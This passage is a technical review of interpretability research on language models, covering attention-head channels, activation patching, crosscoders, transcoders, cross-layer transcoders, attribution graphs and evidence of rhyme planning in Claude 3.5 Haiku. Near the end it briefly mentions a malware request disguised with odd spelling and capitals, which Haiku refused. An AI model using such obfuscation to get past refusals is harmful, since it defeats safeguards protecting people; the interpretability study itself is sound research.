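In every model, at least one of Wang's two directions was nearly perpendicular to the PCA plane. But deleting the PCA directions usually stopped most of the copying too, and in GPT-2 medium and large it stopped slightly more than deleting Wang's directions did.

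The GPT-2 models give stronger evidence that Wang's directions have a special role, because deleting these directions hurt predictions on ordinary text much less than it did in the Pythia models. There, the loss rose by 8 to 10 nats. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8, so the Pythia models could hardly predict text at all, and it isn't surprising that they stopped copying.

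The deletion method may have added to the damage, because deleting a direction from the stream also removes the average value along that direction. When ablating heads, Wang kept their average outputs, because later components depend on that constant and removing it makes a head look more important than it is.

### Which signals cause attention on one prompt?

The weights show which channels a model could use, but not which ones carry a signal on a given input, as Wang acknowledges. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, start instead from a single case of a head attending to a token. The decomposition of the QK matrix turns the attention score into a sum:

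score = Σ σₖ (x_d · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s)

The stream at the current token is x_d, and the stream at the token it attends to is x_s. Each term multiplies the component of x_d along one direction, uₖ, by the component of x_s along another, vₖ, and by a fixed strength σₖ.

Franco and Crovella try to find a signal without which an attention head would not have attended to a given token. They subtract the average score of the other tokens from that token's score and find the smallest set of terms that adds up to the difference. They then look for the earlier components that wrote along the directions in those terms. The resulting subspaces were consistently small, and changing the signals affected the model's performance even though the residual stream as a whole hardly changed.

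*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that one to four terms were typically enough for the heads it examined. This small number comes from how the directions line up with the content of the stream, rather than from a few large values of σₖ. When the experimenters randomly rotated the directions but kept the strengths σₖ the same, the scores no longer depended on just a few terms. The small number also appeared only after training.

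Counting terms this way can understate how many matter. If three terms contribute 4, 3 and −3, the first alone equals the total, but changing either of the others would also change the score. Some heads may also need many dimensions. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) gives the example of heads that detect whether two tokens are identical, a task that need not involve a small subspace.

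*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) improved the method by treating each pairing of an earlier component with a single direction as a separate candidate. The researchers removed the most influential candidates until the head's attention fell below a threshold. For the task with two names, this reduced the average diagram for Gemma-2 2B from 7,086 connections to 215. Across the paper's three tasks, most signals used only one direction.

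When Franco and colleagues gave the models the same task in several languages, the circuits reused heads but often had different signals, which a list of active heads wouldn't show. The researchers also had a language model describe each signal and tested the descriptions on new text. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B, so a one-dimensional signal isn't necessarily interpretable.

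### When patching a subspace misleads

Many experiments on subspaces use activation patching, which runs a model on one prompt but copies part of an activation from a run on another. If the output changes to match the second prompt, researchers usually conclude that the copied part carries the relevant information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how this conclusion can be wrong. Suppose a small network receives a number x and has three neurons:

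- h₁ equals x, but nothing reads it.
- h₂ is always 0, but the output would change if it weren't.
- h₃ equals x, and the output depends on it.

The output is h₃ + 2h₂, which normally equals x. When the network runs with x = 1, we can patch in the sum h₁ + h₂ from a run with x = −1 and leave the difference h₁ − h₂ unchanged. The sum goes from 1 to −1, so h₁ becomes 0 and h₂ becomes −1. The output is now 1 − 2 = −1, as it would be if x were −1, but only because the patch activated h₂, a neuron that is normally dormant.

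One control is to remove the part of the direction that no later component reads, then patch again. In the example, this leaves only h₂, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears. Researchers can also check whether the remaining part varies on ordinary inputs. If it does, and the effect remains after the removal, a dormant pathway is a less likely explanation.

Another control is to copy the component's whole activation. If h₁ and h₂ make up the whole component, copying both has no effect on the output, which reveals the problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only when the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction.

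Methods that learn a direction by rewarding a large effect tend to find such parts. On film reviews, copying only one learned direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B changed the output three times as much as copying the whole activation. Training the direction to match the network's own effect removed most of the excess. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that Wu et al. (2024) dispute the dormant-pathway explanation for the language-model case in the 2023 paper.

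The channels in GPT-2 small are less open to this objection because Merullo and colleagues selected them using the model's weights rather than their effect on its output. Patching their channel reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 97.5% and changed the answer on 35% of prompts. The corresponding figures for a direction trained for its effect were 111.5% and 45.1%. Their removal experiments are better evidence, since removing a dormant direction would have had no effect. The list experiment is more open to the objection because it set components to values from −100 to 100, some of which the model may rarely produce.

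### How close is this to the brain result?

The channels between heads have one to four dimensions, similar to the communication subspace that Semedo found, which has about two. Such small channels are less surprising in a transformer, because a head can use at most 64 dimensions and is only one of many readers. V2 as a whole is more like a layer than a head.

In the brain, the predictive dimensions were different from those with the largest fluctuations. Merullo and colleagues found something similar in inhibition heads, whose strongest components were not the ones the mover head used. However, they measured strength in the weights rather than variance in the activations. Wang did compare directions in the activations with those from PCA, and the high-variance PCA directions mattered about as much for copying as the others.

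High-variance directions also mattered in a much larger model, Llama-3.1 70B. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the model example pairs of descriptions and words, then asked for the word that matched a new description. They kept the directions that held 95% of each layer's variance and looked for a subspace that the middle and late layers shared. When they corrupted the new description, copying this subspace from an intact run restored up to 98% of the lost log-probability of the correct word. Because they selected only high-variance directions, the experiment can't show whether low-variance ones matter too.

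A communication subspace is also specific to a source and a target. The channel from an inhibition head to the mover head is specific in this way, since most of the inhibition head's other components match the mover head poorly. Wang's two directions are not, because many heads throughout the model share them. The residual stream evidently has both narrow connections and widely shared directions.

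Researchers have tested these channels by intervening on them, which nobody did with V1's private dimensions. But they have mostly studied copying, choosing between names and recalling items from a list. In these tasks, they know the correct answer and can write prompts that differ only in a detail such as the order of two names. No one in these experiments looked for a channel that carries a goal or an intention, where it would be much harder to know what to vary.

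## What do dictionaries trained across layers gain?

The experiments on attention heads mostly started from a task with a known answer. Dictionaries that cover several layers are instead trained on ordinary text, so they could in principle pick up computation that nobody thought to look for. The four main designs differ in what the encoder receives and what the decoder produces. In the table, xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, hₗ is the input to that layer's MLP, and yₗ is the MLP's output. A hat marks the dictionary's estimate.

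| Design | What the encoder receives | What the decoder must produce | Error term in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer SAE | The stream at any one layer | The same vector | ‖xₗ − x̂ₗ‖², divided by the variance |
| Crosscoder | The stream at several layers together | The stream at all those layers | Σₗ ‖xₗ − x̂ₗ‖² |
| Transcoder | The input of one MLP | The output of that MLP | ‖yₗ − ŷₗ‖² |
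| Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) | The input of one MLP, for each feature | The outputs of that MLP and all later ones | Σₗ ‖yₗ − ŷₗ‖² |

Each design also needs a sparsity penalty or a limit on the number of active features. Multi-layer SAEs and crosscoders reconstruct activations, which can show that a feature persists across layers. Transcoders and CLTs predict an MLP's output from its input, so they have to model a computation.

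### One dictionary for every layer

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik et al., 2025) trained a single sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of every layer, treating each layer's activation as a separate example. In Pythia-70M, this dictionary left 7–14% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. It did almost as well as five dictionaries trained on one layer each, which left at most 2 percentage points less unexplained.

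This is weaker evidence that features persist than it seems, because for any given token, most features were active at only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token. Lawson and colleagues had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. If a feature is active only at layer 3 for one token and only at layer 9 for another, the variance of its active layer is 9 over both tokens but 0 for each token alone. Across eight models, the variance for a single token was roughly 1–10% of the variance over all tokens.

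One likely reason is that a feature's direction changes with depth, while a multi-layer SAE gives it the same direction at every layer. An ordinary dictionary trained on Pythia-70M's first layer left 7% of the variance unexplained there, but 38% one layer later. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for these changes with the tuned lens's linear maps, but this didn't clearly make features active at more layers. The multi-layer SAE also keeps only the 32 largest feature activations at each layer, so a feature that stays in the residual stream can drop out when later layers add stronger ones.

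A dictionary trained across layers still computes each code from a single layer, so a single-layer dictionary could in principle capture everything in that code. The benefit of training across layers is that the dictionary needs fewer features in total.

### Crosscoders rebuild several layers at once

A crosscoder lets a feature point in a different direction at each layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, compute one code from all the layers and use it to rebuild each of them:

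f = ReLU(Σₗ Eₗ xₗ + a)

x̂ₗ = Dₗ f + bₗ

Every layer has its own encoder Eₗ and decoder Dₗ, but they share the code f. Activity at two layers therefore counts as one feature if it occurs on the same tokens, whatever its direction. The loss is

L = Σₗ ‖xₗ − x̂ₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (Σₗ ‖dᵢₗ‖)

where dᵢₗ is the direction of feature i at layer l. The penalty charges for each layer separately. A feature with value 2 and a direction of length 1 at each of three layers costs 6λ, the same as three single-layer features with value 2. This makes the loss comparable with the total loss of a set of ordinary SAEs.

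Lindsey and colleagues compared crosscoders trained on all layers of an 18-layer model with sets of 18 single-layer SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoders had substantially lower loss. But at large budgets they needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss, because every feature reads from and writes to all 18 layers.

The lower loss doesn't imply that crosscoders found any new computation. If a model's 18 layers added nothing, the stream would be the same at every layer. With a budget of 18,000 features, each single-layer SAE would get 1,000, and all 18 could learn the same ones. A crosscoder could learn 18,000 different features and use all of them at every layer, so its loss would be much lower even though the layers compute nothing. Merging copies of a feature doesn't reduce the penalty, so the advantage comes from using the freed entries for other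 features. Lindsey and colleagues explain their result the same way.

They found an even larger advantage for crosscoders when they counted active features across the whole model. This count also depends on duplication, since a feature that persists across layers counts once in a crosscoder but up to 18 times in a set of SAEs.

Lindsey and colleagues note that researchers could in theory merge the features of single-layer SAEs after training by grouping those that are active on the same tokens, though random differences between training runs make this difficult. If single-layer SAEs matched the crosscoder after their duplicate features were merged and the freed entries reused, the crosscoder's whole advantage would come from less duplication. Poduval and colleagues subtracted the part of each layer that an earlier layer linearly predicts, and a second test would train a crosscoder on the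 remainders. If it still had an advantage, copying alone couldn't explain it.

A crosscoder can also use layer 15 to help rebuild layer 3, although information in the model never flows in that direction. To prevent this, Lindsey and colleagues trained a version in which each feature reads one layer and rebuilds only that layer and later ones. This version needed three to four times as many features to perform as well as the original, so some of the original's advantage may have come from using later layers to rebuild earlier ones.

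Besides removing copies, crosscoders could capture features that single-layer dictionaries miss at every layer, if the penalty counts each active feature once rather than once per layer. Suppose a feature has value 0.8 at each of four layers and the penalty for an active feature is 1. For a single-layer dictionary, omitting the feature adds 0.64 to the loss and including it adds 1, so the dictionary omits it. For a crosscoder, omitting it adds 4 × 0.64 = 2.56 and including it still adds only 1, so the crosscoder includes it. However, the feature is present at every layer, so a probe at one layer might also have found it.

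### Where do new features appear?

Most of the crosscoder's features were strongest at one layer and weaker before and after it, often fading gradually. Their directions were more stable than chance but changed substantially, even across layers where the features remained strong. If the residual stream only carried features forward, their directions would stay the same.

One explanation for the gradual changes is cross-layer superposition, in which several layers each write part of a feature, almost as if in parallel. Lindsey and colleagues point out that one layer could instead produce the feature and the next amplify it, which would fit the changes equally well.

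In a more direct experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on a single MLP. Its encoder read only the MLP's input, but its decoder had to reconstruct both the input and the output. The features fell into three clear groups: those present only in the input, only in the output, or in both. Features found only in the output are candidates for new computation. For features found in both, the directions before and after the MLP were only weakly related. MLPs therefore seem to pass many features on in a new direction without otherwise changing them, which would help explain the drift across layers.

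One of the output-only features responded to words that indicate uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs were features for the individual words in certain contexts. The model appears to form an abstract concept from specific cases, but this may not require a nonlinear computation. Only one of these words can occupy a token position, so adding up the word features would give nearly the same result.

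The MLP could also have amplified a direction that was too weak in the input for the dictionary to record. To rule out both possibilities, researchers could test whether a linear function of the MLP's input predicts its output along the feature's direction. If it doesn't, and changing the input features still changes the output as expected, that would be good evidence of a new nonlinear computation.

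### Do crosscoder features depend on several layers?

A crosscoder feature can have a strong direction at every layer although its value depends on only one. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tested for this by setting one layer's activation to zero at the crosscoder's input. If Sₗ is the average relative change in a feature's value when layer l is missing, their measure of "functional coherence" is

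coherence = (Σₗ Sₗ) / (maxₗ Sₗ)

With eight layers, this measure is 8 if all the layers matter equally and 1 if only one matters. It averaged about 2 for a standard crosscoder on eight middle layers of Pythia-410M. The same formula applied to the lengths of the features' directions gave more than 7, so the directions alone are misleading about how many layers matter.

Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to find cross-layer features, but their coherence measurement does not fully support that conclusion. If a feature keeps the same value through eight layers, the encoder needs to read it only at the layer where it is clearest. The crosscoder variant that reads one layer and reconstructs the later ones would have a coherence of 1 by design, yet it can still describe persistent features.

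The new design, the factorised masked crosscoder, makes two changes. It builds all feature directions from a limited set of shared components, and during training it hides each layer from the encoder with 5% probability but must still reconstruct that layer. The table gives the best features' average F1 score, out of 100, across six tasks that involve identifying properties such as topic, sentiment and programming language.

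| Model | Single-layer SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Factorised crosscoders did best on these tasks in every model, and adding masking lowered their scores each time. In Pythia-410M, however, only combining factorisation with masking raised functional coherence, roughly doubling it. The better task scores evidently came from the shared components and didn't require features to depend on more layers. Part of the rise in coherence is expected, because masking trains the crosscoder to handle the same change that the measure applies.

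Masked, factorised crosscoders also had more features that a language model judged to have a shared meaning, such as US states or verbs of advocacy. The number rose from 160 to 2,045 in GPT-2 small and from 405 to 3,319 in Gemma 2 2B. These features may be more useful, but a single layer could contain them too. Stronger evidence would be a property that probes can read from several layers together but not from any one of them.

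Reconstruction error fell by roughly 25–50% compared with standard crosscoders, although single-layer SAEs still did best on Gemma 2 2B. The standard crosscoders did worse than SAEs in all four models. This seems to contradict Lindsey and colleagues, but they matched the total number of features, while Demou and colleagues used the same training settings for each dictionary. Under those settings, a crosscoder with 16,384 features, 64 of them active, has to reconstruct eight layers, while an SAE of the same size reconstructs only one.

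### Transcoders have to model the computation

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed the transcoder in 2024 as a wider but sparsely active approximation of an MLP. It works like an SAE, except that the encoder takes the MLP's input and the decoder outputs a prediction ŷ of the MLP's output y. The loss is ‖y − ŷ‖² plus a sparsity penalty.

Suppose an MLP receives two bits, a and b, and outputs c = a XOR b. As in the earlier XOR example, SAEs can represent all three bits without learning a rule that connects them. A crosscoder that reads both the input and the output can also show that c is absent from the input, but it doesn't need a rule either. A transcoder does need one, because it must predict c and its encoder never receives c. It could use two features, ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), which add up to c.

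A transcoder may learn a different rule from the one the MLP uses. The MLP might compute c with the two neurons from the earlier example, ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a + b − 1), while the transcoder learns ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a). If all four inputs are equally common, an average of one neuron in the first pair is active at a time, compared with half a feature in the second. A penalty on the number of active features therefore favours the second pair, whichever method the MLP uses. A good transcoder shows that some function of a and b produces c, but researchers have to look at the MLP's neurons to find out how the MLP computes it.

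Transcoders also make it easier to calculate how one feature affects another. Suppose a feature with value 3 writes in a direction whose dot product with a later feature's input direction is 0.5. Its direct contribution to the later feature's input is then 1.5. As Shi and colleagues explain, the 0.5 depends only on the transcoders' weights, so it is the same for every text. With SAEs, the path goes through the MLP's nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection changes with the input.

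Comparisons between transcoders and SAEs conflict. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, and that their advantage grew with model size. Gemma Scope reports that transcoders did worse than SAEs trained on the MLP's output at six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Shi and colleagues note that both papers mention differences in tuning as a possible cause.

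An SAE on the MLP's output also has an easier task, since its encoder receives the vector it must reconstruct. A transcoder has to produce the same vector from the MLP's input, and each of its features applies only one simple nonlinear step. Worse reconstruction could be acceptable in exchange for a model of the MLP's computation.

Measuring how much nonlinear computation transcoders capture requires comparing them with the best linear prediction of the MLP's output. Comparing them with SAEs doesn't show this. Whipp found that the third MLP in GPT-2 is close to linear. In an MLP like that, a transcoder could explain nearly all the variance while capturing only a linear map.

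Transcoder features may not be the model's own units, even when the transcoder is trained across layers. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Bushnaq et al. on a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters. When the researchers made per-layer or cross-layer transcoders larger, the number of features in use grew too. When they split the model's weights directly into simple components, the number of components in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 even as the number available increased eightfold. Transcoder features can also be very narrow, as in one account of addition in which each sum has its own feature. Such features can reproduce the answers as a lookup table does, without revealing a more general method.

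### Cross-layer transcoders

A CLT adds together the contributions of features from different layers. Its prediction of the MLP output at layer l is

ŷₗ = Σₖ≤ₗ Dₖ→ₗ fₖ

where fₖ holds the features read from the MLP's input at layer k, and Dₖ→ₗ holds the directions in which they write to layer l. The prediction for the third layer is therefore D₁→₃ f₁ + D₂→₃ f₂ + D₃→₃ f₃. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, a CLT stands in for the MLPs of an 18-layer model so that researchers can draw attribution graphs.

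The number of decoders in a CLT grows with the square of the number of layers. A model with 16 layers needs 16 decoders for ordinary transcoders but 136 for a CLT. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes a CLT with 65,536 features per layer, trained on the 16-layer model Llama-3.2-1B. Its decoders alone have about 18 billion weights, far more than the model has. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 processors. CLTs trained with the paper's software explained about 70–80% of the variance.

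A CLT can remove duplication. If the MLPs at layers 5 to 8 all write parts of one feature, ordinary transcoders may need four features where a CLT needs only one. But a CLT can also leave out real computation. If layer 8 computes something from what layer 5 wrote, a CLT could predict layer 8's output directly from features at layer 5 or earlier, skipping the intermediate step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small network with known logic, where CLTs can turn a chain of steps into a sum of single steps. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this.

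A smaller set of CLT features could therefore mean either that the CLT has less duplication or that it leaves out steps. To tell which, researchers could change layer 5's output in the model and check whether layer 8's MLP responds. If it does, a CLT that connects only the earlier features to layer 8 has left out a step.

### Sharing a budget of features between layers

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed how a CLT chooses its active features in *Cross-Layer TopK*. The usual method, JumpReLU, sets a feature to zero when its value is below that feature's threshold, and a penalty controls how many features stay active. Per-Layer TopK keeps a fixed number of features at each layer. Cross-Layer TopK ranks the features of all layers together, so some layers can have more active features than others.

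The table gives results for Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, using 32,768 features per layer. Unused features are those that were not active in the last 8.2 million tokens of training.

| Method | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Unused features |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% |

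Cross-Layer TopK used 20% fewer active features than JumpReLU and still left less variance unexplained. Most of that improvement came from switching to Per-Layer TopK, which reduced the unexplained variance by 4.5 percentage points. Sharing the budget between layers reduced it by only another 0.6. JumpReLU also left two fifths of its dictionary unused.

Sharing helped more in the middle of the model. With ten active features at every layer, more than 40% of the variance was unexplained at layers 15 to 19. Cross-Layer TopK used 12 to 14 features at most layers from 10 to 22 but fewer than one, on average, at the last layer. Compared with using ten at every layer, this lowered the error at 27 layers and raised it at the last nine.

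These numbers do not show where the model computes most. Some early layers also got many features, and the last layers needed few of their own, probably because an early feature can help to predict every later MLP.

These results show how to train a CLT, but not whether CLTs find computation that per-layer transcoders miss, because all these dictionaries are CLTs. Even the best one left more than a quarter of the variance unexplained. In further experiments, doubling the number of features reduced the unexplained share by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features reduced it by about 9%. These are relative reductions, so a share of 27% would fall only to about 24% with twice as many features.

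### Predicting the next layer's features

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, trained the features at one layer to predict the features at the next. If zₜ is the code at layer t, the decoder turns it into a predicted activation for layer t + 1. That layer's encoder then turns the prediction into a code, ẑₜ₊₁, and the loss is

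L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

In the first phase of training, the dictionaries learn to predict the next layer's full activation with 64 active features. In the second, they switch to the loss above, with 32 active features. This phase starts at the last layer, where the features have to reproduce the model's output probabilities, and works backwards.

Of these designs, this one is closest to reduced-rank regression, because it chooses features by how well they predict a target in the next layer. In the earlier example, where direction u was large and direction v was small but only v affected the later layer, this loss would favour v.

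Kaneko and colleagues measured how strongly each feature connects to features in the next layer. In GPT-2 small, the five strongest connections accounted for 50% of the total with the new method, compared with 35% for crosscoders, 32% for CLTs and 21% for ordinary SAEs. The new method also scored highest in the other seven models. A control that had the same first training phase but kept predicting full activations in the second scored far lower, so the improvement came from the sparse target and not from extra training.

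Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that this measure overlaps with what the method is trained to do, and they give more weight to experiments that change the features. In one, they tried to make the models' text more positive or negative and their answers more truthful, adjusting each method so that it changed the output probabilities by the same amount. The new method had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and was significantly better than every alternative in 12. Removing its most active features also disrupted the output more than removing those of SAEs trained on the model's output, with a KL divergence of 0.216 compared with 0.185.

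These results are good evidence that the model uses the features, but not that the features reveal new computation. A feature that the residual stream simply carries forward is easy to predict and can have a single strong successor. In GPT-2 Large, for example, a feature for positive evaluations such as "excellent performance" kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. Other features changed across layers, such as one for speech that split into a feature for what was said and another for who said it.

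To separate the two cases, researchers could first find the features at layer t + 1 that a linear map from the residual stream at layer t can't predict. The new method would have captured something beyond persistence if it predicted those features better than a transcoder did, and if changing their predicted causes in the model also changed the features.

### Training can settle on the wrong features

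Tang and colleagues prove that the losses used to train all these dictionaries have many spurious minima, where training can stall even though a better solution exists.

The simplest example has two true features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a dictionary with room for both. Suppose one dictionary entry responds equally to both features and the other is unused. The best output for the first entry is then the average of the two directions, (½, ½). It reconstructs each feature with a squared error of ¼ + ¼ = ½, so the total loss is 1 when the two features are weighted equally. A dictionary with a separate entry for each feature would have a loss of 0.

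Training may nevertheless get stuck predicting the average. No decoder does better than the average while the encoder is fixed, and no small change to the encoder alone lowers the loss. Lowering the loss requires changing both together, but the gradient is zero for each, so ordinary gradient descent changes neither.

Tang and colleagues extend this to larger dictionaries. Whenever an encoder can divide the true features into groups that each activate one dictionary entry, and at least one group contains several features, the loss has a spurious minimum at that arrangement. Features with subtypes create a similar problem. One entry might respond only to border collies, while another responds to every other breed of dog and looks like a general dog feature.

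The proof uses an approximate loss that treats true features as if they occurred one at a time, and it doesn't establish how often training gets stuck. Restarting unused entries can help. When Tang and colleagues did this for an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, the SAE reached a lower final loss.

They also tested several designs on artificial data with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions. They counted a feature as recovered if some dictionary entry had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with it. A TopK SAE recovered 85%, a crosscoder 56% and a transcoder 24%. But SAEs with ReLU or JumpReLU recovered none at this threshold, so details of training can matter more than whether a dictionary covers one layer or several.

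Fixing some dictionary entries to known features in advance slightly raised recovery of the remaining features, to 58% for the crosscoder and 25% for the transcoder. This requires researchers to know some of the features already.

In this theory, every true feature has a direction in both the dictionary's input and its target. A transcoder therefore only has to find features that persist, even though it is meant to model how an MLP produces new ones. A benchmark for new computation would need features that exist only in the target, such as the XOR of two input features, and a known set of steps that produces them.

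## Are circuits traced through these dictionaries the model's own, and do they show planning?

Researchers at Anthropic developed CLTs mainly to trace how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied one to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have worked out that the state is Texas, or it may have memorised the answer. A dictionary can show that a Texas feature is active, but not whether that feature led to "Austin". To find out, the researchers drew an attribution graph, which maps how features affect one another for a single prompt.

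### Building the graph

The method in *Circuit Tracing* starts by replacing every MLP with the CLT's prediction of its output. This "replacement model" can be a poor copy of the original. With a CLT of 10 million features for an 18-layer model, the two models had the same top prediction for the next token on only 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because the researchers kept only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Agreement can be much higher on narrower material, where *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on the prompts it studied.

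Errors build up from layer to layer, and accurate reconstruction doesn't always prevent this. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes dictionaries trained with an extra loss term that helps their outputs work with later layers. Without that term, reconstruction error stayed very low, but replacing layers with the dictionaries changed the model's output more.

To study one prompt, researchers therefore correct the copy by adding back the difference between each MLP's real output and its predicted output as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each token attends to each earlier one) and the factors that normalise the residual stream at their values from the original run. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, however bad the CLT is, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the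 same way.

Once these parts are frozen, the only nonlinear step left is deciding whether each feature is active. As with ordinary transcoders, each feature's direct effect on a later one is then its value times a weight. Here the weight sums over all the paths between the two features through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. For example, if a Texas feature receives 3 from Dallas features, 1 from an error term and −0.5 from another feature, its total input is 3.5. The graph's nodes are features, input tokens, error terms and possible output tokens, and its edges are the direct effects. Error terms have no incoming edges, so causes cannot be traced back past them.

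Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute values of the edges into each node, rescale them to add up to 1, and put them in a matrix A. The influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This cuts the number of nodes roughly tenfold and edges about 500-fold. On one prompt, it left 55 nodes. The researchers then label the features and group similar ones by hand, for example under "Texas" or "say a capital".

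### Testing the graph in the real model

The graph describes the copy, so researchers test it by changing features in the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate Texas step, although the graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

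Some of these tests can hardly fail. If the graph shows that feature A directly excites feature B, changing A will almost certainly change B, because the edge already measures that linear effect. Testing whether the change spreads through B to later features and the output is more informative. Researchers also often have to set a feature to a negative multiple of its normal value to change the answer, and they usually report results for the choice of layers that gives the largest effect.

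*Circuit Tracing* includes more systematic checks. The researchers individually removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, and the effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. They also made the same change in the copy and the original. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the two models diverged considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short causal chains than for long ones.

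### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features and how much of unexplained error. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines them for groups of features, but they also apply to a whole graph. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens entirely through features. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error terms, weighting nodes by their influence on the output.

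Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error term, and that feature gets half its input from tokens and half from another error term. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5)/(1 + 0.8), or about 0.67. Completeness is higher because it also counts the explained part of a path that starts at an error term.

| Source | Dictionary | Tested on | Replacement | Completeness |
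|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Circuit Tracing* | Per-layer transcoders | 18-layer model, one prompt | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| *Circuit Tracing* | CLT | The same prompt | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | CLT, Per-Layer TopK | Qwen3-8B-Base, 100 prompts | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | CLT, Cross-Layer TopK | The same prompts | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Draye and colleagues | CLTs | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | About 0.8 | About 0.95 |

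The sources use different models and prompts, so only rows from the same source are comparable. *Circuit Tracing* also reports that moving from per-layer transcoders to CLTs improved the graphs more than any other change, on average over many prompts.

On the single prompt in the table, though, completeness hardly differs between the two designs, so the CLT's higher replacement score may come mostly from shorter paths. If every node gets 80% of its input from features, a path with two steps retains 64% of the influence and one with four steps retains 41%. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. A dictionary can therefore raise its replacement score by leaving out steps, whether those steps were copies or real computation.

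For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the CLT reduced to features at layer 1. That makes the graph much easier to read. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening one another from layer to layer, an interaction the CLT's graph does not show.

High average scores also don't rule out complete failures on individual prompts. Haiku refused a request for malware that Lindsey's team had disguised with odd spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

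### A rhyme chosen in advance

Planning is a useful test of these graphs because a plan is a simple kind of goal, in which the model represents an outcome in advance and this affects the steps towards it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for the rhyming sound activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The rabbit features later promoted the final word. The researchers had expected the model to pick a rhyme only on reaching the last word.

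The researchers then suppressed the rabbit and habit features and activated a feature for "green", one token position at a time. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. The rabbit features also appeared in the graph for "like", a word in the middle of the line. Suppressing them there made the model write a different transition that suited "habit".

In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated a feature for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the artificial plan evidently overrode the original task. This shows that the model can write towards a word set in advance. The suppression experiments are better evidence that it normally does so, because they removed a signal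 that the model had produced itself.

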